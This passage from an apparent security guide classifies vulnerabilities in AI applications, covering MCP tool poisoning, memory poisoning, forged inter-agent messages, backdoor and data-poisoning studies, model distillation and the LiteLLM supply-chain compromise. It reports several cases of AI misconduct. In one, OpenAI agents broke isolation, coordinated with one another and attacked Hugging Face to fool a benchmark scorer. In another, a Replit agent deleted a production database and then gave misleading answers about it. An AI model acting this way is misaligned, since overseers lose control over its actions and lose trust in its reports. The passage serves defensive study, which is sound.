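Krakauer and Schaad also rated how far a developer can rely on each fix. They gave a control high confidence if a test could prove that it worked and nobody could get round it without finding a bug. Rejecting expired login tokens met this standard, but filtering planted instructions didn't, because an attacker can rephrase them. They gave all three entries under "protocol" low confidence. In their case study of a company's file-transfer server, developers tried to mark outside content so that the model would treat it as data, but this failed because nothing in the protocol recognised the marks.

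This is a single case, and a researcher took part in the work. The paper also covers only what a server's developer can do, not defences in the host, so "Protocol" in the table doesn't rule those out. The shop runs the host and can defend against tool poisoning by pinning descriptions, restricting its mail tool or disconnecting the delivery firm's server.

Protocol changes can also create new places for ordinary mistakes. The July 2026 version removed sessions, and with them the risk of session hijacking. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a reference, such as a basket number, which the model passes back. Akamai warns that this kind of state creates new ways to reach customer data. If the orders server accepted any valid reference without checking who sent it, one customer could open another's basket. This would be a missing access check (MCP07), which can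 occur even when the model works as intended.

### Whether MCP needs a class of its own

Shen and colleagues argue that existing lists miss what is distinctive about MCP. They searched the specification for anything an attacker could control, compared the results with existing lists, and kept only threats that someone had demonstrated, which left 38 categories. They point out that a poisoned description would have to go under supply chain compromise in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional systems, although the mechanism is quite different. A rug pull partly fits several entries on OWASP's agentic list but matches none exactly. These attacks need different defences, so a developer can't choose one from the label "prompt injection" alone.

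That argument is convincing for descriptions but much weaker for the rest of the list. The first seven of the 38 categories include identity spoofing, stolen credentials, excessive permissions and command injection, all of which are older than MCP. Shen and colleagues also say that no single existing entry adequately describes the CVE-2025-6514 incident, but it is command injection that starts in a login step. Willison, writing about Invariant Labs' experiments, treated even the new attacks as prompt injection and confused deputies. The protocol's maintainers similarly argue on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that a tool with unrestricted command-line access is dangerous however it reaches the host, and that MCP mainly makes it easier to combine tools from several servers.

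One way to classify a particular flaw is to imagine that the shop's developers had connected the delivery firm's service with their own code. They would have written the tool's description themselves, so the firm could not have poisoned it, changed it after approval or used it to redirect the shop's mail. Those flaws depend on letting another company write text that the model treats as instructions for using a tool, so any other plugin system that allowed this would have them too. Even with the developers' own code, the firm could still hide an instruction in a parcel's status, and a missing access check would be just as serious.

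MCP is therefore worth recording as the location of a vulnerability, with the mechanism named beside it, as in "MCP, prompt injection through a tool description" or "MCP, command injection during login". From the location, investigators can tell which text and which connection to examine. Shen and colleagues number their categories from MCP-01 to MCP-38, a format that differs from OWASP's only by a hyphen, so the two lists are easy to confuse. Command injection is MCP-07 in Shen and colleagues' taxonomy but MCP05 in OWASP's, where MCP07 means missing authentication.

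A report should also name every server connected at the time and include the descriptions the model received. In the second Cursor experiment, someone who examined only the email server would have found nothing wrong with it.

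## Agents: memory, identity and other agents

A list of connected servers won't explain a leak that began with a note the assistant saved three weeks earlier. Memory is one of four things that an agent adds to a model with tools:

- *Many steps.* An agent chooses a series of actions, and the series can do harm that no single action does. The shop's assistant might refund a kettle as damaged and, ten steps later, refund it again as lost in the post. Either refund would pass the checks by itself.
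- *Lasting memory.* Text from one session can influence another.
- *Credentials of its own.* The agent logs in to other systems under its own account, or with access that a user or another agent has handed to it.
- *Messages from other agents.* Some of what the agent reads comes from programs like itself.

A flaw belongs in this class only if it depends on one of the four. The toaster complaint doesn't qualify because it was in the document store rather than the assistant's memory, the attack would have worked under the employee's own login, and emailing a customer's orders to a stranger was harmful regardless of the steps before it.

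### The OWASP agentic list

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the agentic list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* because they felt OWASP's earlier work on excessive agency didn't go deep enough. The table condenses each entry's definition from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026). Its last two columns compare the entries with the 2026 LLM list.

| Entry | What goes wrong | New or restated | Nearest LLM entry |
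|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is working towards | Restated | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Restated | LLM03 Excessive Agency |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits or passes on authority that it shouldn't have | Partly new | LLM03 Excessive Agency |
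| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, prompt or other agent that it loads while running is malicious | Restated | LLM04 Supply Chain |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Restated | LLM10 Improper Output Handling |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False or hostile text in memory steers later behaviour | Partly new | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning |
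| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged, altered or repeated messages | New | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | New | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing | Restated | LLM07 Misinformation |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts against its operator's interests | New | None |

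The third column involves some judgement. ASI06 is only partly new because LLM05 already covers poisoned document stores. ASI09 differs from LLM07 because an attacker may have arranged the convincing answer.

At launch, the new entries had less evidence behind them than the restated ones. Sotiropoulos and colleagues named a case for four of the five restated entries, such as EchoLeak for ASI01, but for only two of the five new or partly new entries. Those two cases were an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini for ASI06 and a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a production database for ASI10.

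### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means getting a false fact or an unauthorised instruction into an agent's memory, where it influences later sessions. It could happen to the shop like this:

1. A customer emails about a scratched blender and mentions that the shop has excused her from sending photos of damaged goods. This is untrue.
2. The assistant deals with the case and saves a note about her, which includes the exemption.
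3. A month later, she reports a broken coffee machine. The application starts a new session, and its search picks out the note.
4. The note enters the prompt as the assistant's own record.
5. The assistant refunds the coffee machine without asking for a photo.

The second email contains nothing suspicious, so an investigator who reads only that session will find no attack. The note won't look suspicious either, because the assistant wrote it in its usual style. The shop could store the source of each statement with the note, so that "the customer says she is exempt" doesn't become "the customer is exempt".

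The customer in this example needs no access to the memory store. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an experiment called MINJA, in which attackers tried to plant records in agents' memory using only queries and succeeded 98.2% of the time. That figure measures only the planting. A planted record does harm only if a later search retrieves it and the model then acts on it.

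But an attacker who plants a note in memory once gets another chance each time the search retrieves it, as with repeated injection attempts. Suppose the model acts on the note 5% of the time, and the search retrieves it in 20 later sessions. If the sessions were independent, the probability that the model would act on the note at least once would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Businesses already use memory poisoning for advertising. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 different prompts in 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor, and tried to plant recommendations in assistants' memory. They typically sat behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Anyone can download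 ready-made code for such buttons.

Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, so the count shows that companies think the method is worth trying, but not how many assistants hold planted advice. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The risk also goes beyond advertising. Many of the sites have public comment sections, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that has stored a site as trustworthy may also trust what strangers post there.

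These links are awkward to classify because the company's text appears in the box meant for the user's message. A defence that treats only web pages and documents as untrusted would let them through. They are still indirect prompt injection under the authority test, because the user clicked a button but didn't write the instruction, and the company has no right to set the user's preferences. Microsoft labels the campaign with three techniques: a malicious link, prompt injection and memory poisoning. The memory poisoning label matters for the repair because blocking the link leaves the stored recommendation in place until someone deletes it.

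The test for suspicious documents, comparing answers with and without them, also works for memory. If a strange answer disappears when memory is turned off, the next step is to find the session that created the memory entry.

### Identity and borrowed authority

Agents can pass credentials to one another, which may give some agents more access than anyone intended. In an example from Sotiropoulos's slides, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub access token because it manages repository settings. When it hands a task to an agent with fewer privileges, it passes the token along. An attacker who can reach only the second agent then gets it to make a private repository public.

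The mistake was handing the token to the second agent. This resembles excessive agency, but the first agent needed the token for its job. A token valid only for the original task would be useless to the second agent. Removing the first agent's permissions would stop it from working.

*Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which researchers needed only a single edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's AI platform. One compromised agent could then take over every other agent in the same project. If a company keeps its website agent and its payments agent in one project on a platform with such a flaw, it has to treat a compromise of either as a compromise of both. The case fits ASI03 better than ASI10, despite the word "rogue" in the headline, because the problem is how far one permission reached.

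*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes another case from the same month, in which Manifold Security found that any browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude's extension waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that the click was real, so another extension could forge one. Manifold rated the flaw high, and critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

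Even a model that refused every planted instruction would have been vulnerable, because the forged click started a task that Anthropic had written. The coding mistake is an ordinary missing check, but it also belongs under agents because the rival extension used access that the user had given to the assistant.

### Messages between agents

Suppose the shop moves refunds to a second agent, and the support assistant sends it the message "Refund $180, approved by an employee" when no employee has approved anything. This could have happened in two ways, and each needs a different fix.

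Someone may have forged a message that appears to come from another agent. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent using a copy of a real one's description, after which the other agents send it their instructions. Hossain and colleagues explain that this can work because agents often recognise each other by role descriptions in the conversation, whereas ordinary distributed systems use cryptographic proof. Signed messages would provide that proof and fix the problem.

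Or the assistant may really have sent the message, because a customer falsely told it by email that an employee had approved the refund. A signature would then prove only that the message came from the assistant, not that an employee approved the refund. The refund agent needs to check the approval against a record that the assistant can't write to.

An investigator should therefore first check whether the named sender sent the message. If it didn't, the flaw is ASI07. If it did, the investigator should examine what the sender had read, and also report the receiving agent's failure to check the message.

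Errors can spread between agents the same way attacks do. In Sotiropoulos's example of a cascading failure, a security agent mistakes normal network traffic for an attack, other agents accept the alert, and together they shut down parts of a healthy network. Hossain and colleagues point out that identical models can fail together, so a second agent that checks the first will help less if both use the same model.

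### A break-in with no outside attacker

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no outsider had told them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety organisation.

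OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a benchmark. Each agent had to exploit a particular program through a particular vulnerability, but the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

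Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. In the cases the investigators saw, reasoning about tampering with records was always about deceiving the scorer, not people.

Messages from other agents played a large part. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have treated such assignments as instructions, and one researcher told Wijk's team that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases. By the authority test, this resembles prompt injection, because nobody had put one agent in charge of the others. But obedience can't fully explain what happened, because many agents were already looking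 for ways to cheat when they found the messages.

The incident involved an outside attacker from Hugging Face's point of view, but not from OpenAI's. The weaknesses in Hugging Face's servers were vulnerabilities that anyone could have used. The failed isolation at OpenAI was also a flaw, which someone was responsible for and could fix. Both companies can record these flaws without deciding why the agents behaved as they did.

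The findings on motive are less certain than those on what happened. The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also chose the period they could examine, and the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

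### Are rogue agents a vulnerability class?

OWASP includes rogue agents among the ten security risks on its list. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that the entry covers how an agent behaves after it has gone off course, not the initial intrusion, which may have been an injection or a malicious component. On this view, the vulnerability is that nothing contained the agent. Snyk's *Rogue agents* points out that each of a rogue agent's actions can look reasonable, so rules that check one action at a time miss the harmful pattern. Operators can address this gap without knowing why the agent changed.

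The opposing view is that the fault lies in the model's aims, and that calling it a vulnerability sends the report to the wrong people. MITRE's definition requires an exploitable flaw, and in the Replit case nobody exploited anything. The agent invented a maintenance task, deleted the database and then gave misleading answers about it. Better isolation would have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have changed how the model behaves the next time it gets an impossible task. Only the model's developer can determine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, a question METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask, according to The Decoder.

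Both views are right about part of the problem, and a report can list the parts as separate findings. The agent's ability to delete a production database is excessive agency, which the operator can fix the same day. The invented task and the misleading answers should go to the model's developer as a second finding, with the full record of the session. ASI10 is a useful label for the whole incident, but it shouldn't be the only one, because it doesn't identify anything to repair.

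It also helps to ask how the agent went wrong. In 2024, the security company Trend Micro divided rogue AI into malicious systems that attackers install, systems that attackers subvert, and accidental cases caused by human error or the limits of the technology. In the first two categories, how the attacker got in needs its own label. The question about the model's aims is hardest to avoid in the accidental cases.

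### How well researchers understand each kind of flaw

The table shows how many of Hossain and colleagues' 85 papers deal with each of their four layers. A paper can count towards more than one layer, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Layer | Flaws in the layer | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (what the agent takes in) | Direct and indirect prompt injection, jailbreaks, perturbations | 56 | 66% |
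| Brain (reasoning, planning and memory) | Backdoors, manipulated reasoning, hijacked goals, memory poisoning | 35 | 41% |
| Interaction (other agents and shared stores) | Injected messages, impersonation, corrupted knowledge bases | 24 | 28% |
| Action (tools and code) | Misused tools, hijacked functions, code injection, sandbox escape | 4 | 4.7% |

The review's categories are less settled than its percentages suggest. It counts 13 types of vulnerability, but its main table has the 15 listed above, and both memory poisoning and knowledge base corruption appear in two layers. The 4.7% figure is also doubtful, because the main table cites nine different works under the action layer, which would be about 11% of 85. The action layer would still have the least research of the four.

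Some flaws are well understood even though few papers covered them. Only three papers dealt with code injection and two with sandbox escape, in which code gets out of the restricted environment meant to hold it. But programmers have worked on both problems in ordinary software for decades, and many of their fixes apply to agents too. Memory poisoning also had three papers, but it has no such history. Signatures are a well-understood way to detect forged messages between agents, but persuasion by a genuine sender is not well understood.

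A problem can also be widely studied without being under control. Prompt injection had 36 papers, the most of any type, but developers still can't prevent it reliably. Across the review, 47 papers focused on attacks and 12 on defences.

None of the benchmarks covered in Chu's survey of 116 papers, which runs to April 2026, includes attacks that carry over from one session to the next. One person classified all the papers, so the finer counts could be off, but this finding doesn't depend on them. A vendor's low injection rate in single-session tests is therefore no evidence that its agent's memory is safe. To test the memory, the shop would have to plant a false exemption in one session, then start a new session and see whether the assistant still asks for the photo.

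## Models: poisoning, backdoors, copying and theft

Suppose the shop's assistant writes nonsense whenever an email contains a particular string. The developers turn off its memory, tools and document search, but the nonsense continues. They then send the string to the same model from a ten-line test program and get the same result. This is a model flaw, because it would remain if the same weights ran in a different, well-built program. The shop rents its model and can't move the weights, but calling the same version of the model directly is a good substitute. The developers should also try the string on an unrelated model, since some strings might confuse any model.

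Prompt injection only partly passes this test. The model's tendency to obey planted text would move with the weights, but the toaster leak would not, because a well-built program would restrict the mail tool. Copying and theft belong in this class for another reason: the attacker wants the model itself.

### Attacks by goal and stage

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and by whether they happen during training or after deployment. The table combines its lists for predictive and generative AI.

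| Attacker's goal | During training | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: make the system slow or useless | Poisoning that spoils the model's output | Queries that use up time and energy |
| Integrity: make it produce wrong output | Targeted poisoning, backdoors | Prompt injection, perturbed images and recordings |
| Privacy: learn something secret | Backdoors that leak information | Model extraction, recovery of training data |
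| Misuse: get past limits on what the model will do | None listed | Jailbreaks |

"Privacy" here covers the model owner's secrets as well as personal data, so copying a model counts as a privacy attack. The stage helps show who can fix the flaw. For example, the shop can limit how long its assistant spends on an email, but only someone who can change the model can remove a backdoor.

### Poisoning and backdoors

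In *data poisoning*, the attacker adds or changes training examples. In *model poisoning*, the attacker controls the model's parameters. Either can create a *backdoor*, which is unwanted behaviour tied to a trigger, so the model behaves normally in tests that don't include the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor attack requires control over both the training data and the later input. At the shop, an attacker could easily control the input, since anyone can email the assistant a trigger.

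The real attacks they describe targeted systems that kept learning from public input. Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. The shop's assistant doesn't learn this way, because its notes and closed cases are stored outside the model's weights. If the shop trained a model on those cases, a customer's email could become training data.

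Models trained on the public web are also exposed to poisoning. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

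They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through each model's training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

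They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough to produce a working backdoor.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If poisoning required a fixed percentage of the training text, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

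In fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts an already trained model, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a backdoor that made it comply with a harmful request when the trigger came after it. This is a training attack that enables misuse, a combination that NIST's index does not include.

The study doesn't show that 250 documents would give an attacker useful control over a leading model. The researchers chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data, and the backdoor would have to survive later training. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Still, a larger training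 set didn't dilute the poison, so size alone is not a reason for reassurance.

### Poison that passes inspection

Developers can screen training data before using it, but screening can fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude write harmful training data for a small research model and practise getting it past a safety screen. With enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed the screen and still made the model misaligned, so that the model acted against its developers' intentions.

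Testing a batch of data by training a model on it can fail too. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisoned data that did almost nothing until they added clean data. Their main experiment relied on an earlier finding that a model can pass on a habit to a copy of itself through unrelated text:

1. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German.
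2. They trained a fresh copy of the model on those lists. It never answered in German.
3. They trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or none. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Their explanation is that every poisoned example combines the task (continuing a list of numbers) with the trigger (the name Michael). A model trained only on those examples links German with the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. Adding clean examples, which show the same task without German, makes the model link German with the name instead.

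A simple statistical model gives the share of the habit that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + b/P + b/(a + qC))

*P* is the number of poisoned examples and *C* the number of clean ones. *q* ranges from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they involve the same task. The constants *a* and *b* represent how hard it is for the model to link the habit with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With *a* = 50, *b* = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% with no clean data or with unrelated clean data, and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% means little.

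The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading under a special system prompt. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned responses 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When clean examples made up 80% of a training set of the same size, the rate rose to 15.7%. When the clean examples were maths problems, the rate was 6.0%.

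These experiments mostly involved fine-tuning two small language models, so they don't show how common the effect is when large ones are trained. They also don't contradict Souly and colleagues' finding that extra clean text made little difference. In that study, the poisoned documents were always a tiny part of a large clean collection, which may already have supplied the contrast.

A company could buy a batch of training data, train a small model on it and find nothing wrong, then unknowingly create the backdoor by adding its own clean examples. Testing a model trained on the full mixture would be better, but the test would still have to include the trigger. The company could also remove the trigger from the data. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. In practice, the trigger might be a template or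 tag that identifies one source of data. The researchers suggest standardising such features before mixing sources, but have not tested this.

### Copying a model through its answers

*Model extraction* means learning about a model, or reproducing it, by sending it queries. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that queries cannot produce an exact copy, and that even a functionally equivalent one can take a prohibitive amount of computation. In *distillation*, the copier trains a weaker model on a strong model's answers, and the result only has to do well on the tasks the copier cares about. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, so distillation is an attack only when the copier lacks permission.

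In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed a larger campaign to Alibaba. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, the campaign involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

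The February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. A limit low enough to stop the copying would therefore have affected ordinary customers too, so the provider has to look for patterns across accounts. According to a joint advisory on distillation by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), the copiers try to prevent this by spreading requests across cloud providers and resellers. The agencies name the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI.

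The number of exchanges measures the scale of the copying, but not how much the copiers' models improved. Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to copying, but it also raises the security concern that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data that copiers collected by around 90 to 99%. A reduction of that size would leave between 1.5 and 15 million exchanges from a campaign of 151 million. The upper figure is close to the total for the three campaigns Anthropic reported in February.

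### Stealing the weights

An attacker can instead steal the file that holds the weights, for example from a badly secured server. The two attacks need different defences.

| | Distillation | Weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | An imitation | The exact model, including any backdoor |
| Way in | The interface that answers customers' queries | Storage, a server or an employee's account |
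| What to look for in the logs | Coordinated queries from many accounts | Unusual access to the model's files |
| Main repair | Detect and block the campaign | Fix the access control |

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a 2026 case in which operators obtained the models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. They manipulated their interactions with the models, without breaking encryption or compromising a database, so the case belongs under extraction. It also belongs under data leakage because the reasoning was meant to stay hidden.

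Some attacks fall between the two columns. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment that recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals of the hardware running them. They count this as extraction, although the attacker didn't need to train an imitation on the model's answers. They also note that attackers often use extraction to prepare other attacks, such as perturbations calculated from the weights.

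A server that lets a thief copy a model's weights has an ordinary access-control flaw under the test of moving the weights. A report should record both that flaw and the loss of the model. Distillation is harder to fix because a model has to answer queries to be useful, and each answer gives a copier material to train on.

Sources also put copying under different headings. OWASP covers it under unbounded consumption and NIST under privacy, while Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) groups it with scams and influence operations. Writing "copying through queries" beside the label avoids confusion.

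### Supply chain and jailbreaks

The poisoning label describes what somebody did to a model, while the supply chain label describes how the model reached its user. If the shop downloaded a model with a backdoor, both labels would apply. If a company poisoned its own model by training it on customers' messages, only the poisoning label would apply. A model file that runs malicious code when it loads belongs under supply chain, but it isn't poisoned unless someone also changed the model's behaviour.

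A jailbreak passes the test for a model flaw, because the same wording may work on the same weights in another program, but NIST classifies jailbreaks as misuse. Unlike in most security attacks, the attacker is the user and may gain no access to anyone else's data or systems. If a jailbreak makes an agent open files that the user is not authorized to read, the operator has a security flaw to fix, in addition to the provider's misuse problem.

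### Why model flaws seldom get CVE numbers

A CVE record works well for a bug like the one in Langroid, which version 0.53.15 fixes, but the CVE system suits backdoors poorly for three reasons.

- *There may be no faulty line of code.* The training program can work exactly as its developers intended and still learn the attacker's pattern. The flaw is then in the weights, where nobody can point to one wrong number.
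- *There may be no version that fixes it.* Retraining without the poisoned data should remove a backdoor, but only if the developer can find that data. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights and give weaker guarantees. Vassilev and colleagues call many defences "empirical and limited", meaning that developers use them because they seem to work and a new attack may defeat them.
- *There may be no clear owner.* One party may have published the poisoned page, another collected it, another trained the model and another adapted it. If the weights are public, the original developer can't recall the copies.

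Ma and colleagues' study of vulnerability records fits this account. In all 41 cases where the exploit needed the model to act, the flaw was in how an application handled the model's output. But the sample came from a list of software components, so this result is weak evidence about models.

Some cases may still qualify for a CVE number despite these obstacles. If someone identifies a published model file and the trigger that activates its backdoor, there is a specific product to name in the record, and the publisher can withdraw the file. For other cases, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has its own identifiers, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning and NISTAML.031 for model extraction. These identify types of attack, so a report still has to give the model's exact version and the conditions that trigger the behaviour. "Model poisoning" has three numbers, depending on whether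 the attack harms availability, harms integrity or comes through a supplier. The taxonomy's web page also notes an error on the first page of the index that lists these numbers, so it is safest to give the attack's name as well.

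## Supply chain: components that are bad when they arrive

A flaw belongs under supply chain if a component from another party, such as a model or a package, was malicious, tampered with or vulnerable before the application used it. This test applies to each update, so a package that was harmless for a year can introduce a supply-chain flaw in its next version.

An AI application has more kinds of component to check than ordinary software does.

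| Component | What it is | What can be wrong on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Package | A code library | Malware or an ordinary bug |
| Weights | The files that hold a trained model | A backdoor, or code that runs when a file loads |
| Adapter | Extra weights that change a model's behaviour | The same as for weights |
| Dataset | Examples for training or testing | Poisoned examples |
| MCP server | A program that offers tools | Malicious code or tool descriptions |
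| Agent skill | A folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads when a task calls for it | Malicious instructions or scripts |
| Instruction file | Text in a code project that tells coding agents how to work on it | Malicious instructions |
| Hosted model | A model that the company rents | Any flaw in the provider's model |

Hosted models are the hardest to check because the customer never receives a file. The model can change while its name stays the same. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested a model labelled DeepSeek V3.2 through DeepSeek's public interface, but some responses in the same period carried the identifier of a V4 model. The shop should therefore log both the model name it requests and the identifier returned with each answer.

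### Model files that run code

Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file is a small program that rebuilds the object. It can also call other functions, so whoever writes the file can run any code on the computer that loads it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) compares a harmless model file with one that contains a command to delete the computer's files. It also lists several other ways of saving models that have the same weakness, including joblib and dill.

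The safetensors format stores only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so the file contains no code that an attacker could run when it is loaded. The model itself can still be malicious, because a backdoor in the weights would survive conversion to the new format. Developers also often leave the old pickle file next to the new one. According to *PickleBall* (2025), repositories that offer both formats had 1.70 billion downloads a month. Even when a repository has a safetensors file, the shop would have to check which file its software loads.

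*DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 popular, recently created Hugging Face repositories and found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). Hugging Face's scanner had results for 8,859 of the files.

| Scanner's label | Files | Share of scanned files |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

The 0.2% is not an estimate of how many files are malicious. The scanner had no valid result for 685 of the pickle files, and it gave a third of those it did scan the middle label, which leaves the decision to the user. Scanners also miss attacks. *PickleBall* built two backdoored models that passed two leading scanners. A scanner has to classify function calls as safe or dangerous, but some functions are useful to both attackers and honest developers. It may also read the file differently from the program that later loads it. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) looks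 for such differences between implementations of pickle.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets an application call models from many providers through one interface. In March 2026, attackers used it to steal passwords and keys from the computers that installed it:

1. On March 19, attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026).
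2. LiteLLM's build system installed the compromised scanner automatically, and the attackers obtained credentials for publishing LiteLLM.
3. On March 24, they uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages.
4. The malware in those versions searched each computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's.

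The attackers changed only LiteLLM's published packages, so reading its public source code would not have revealed the attack. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that its official container image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) was safe because it pinned its packages to specific versions.

LiteLLM says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible, because that many downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, well above LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700. Over the longer period, the rate would be about 780 a minute, or 46% of the usual rate. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations were fetching whatever version was newest.

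The number of victims is less certain. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, confirmed a breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a class action affecting more than 40,000 people. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 automated build pipelines (SC Media, 2026, *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations*). CloudSEK describes these figures as reconstructed exposure that still needs independent verification. The pipeline figure is hard to reconcile with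 119,000 downloads unless many pipelines shared copies or CloudSEK counted some that never installed the bad versions.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this to a key that LiteLLM had published by mistake in May. Staff removed the file containing the key but never revoked the key, and it eventually gave the attacker control of all the company's code repositories.

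| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Way in | Compromised Trivy scanner | Exposed key that nobody revoked |
| Publication | Directly to PyPI | Through LiteLLM's own release system |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Downloads | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
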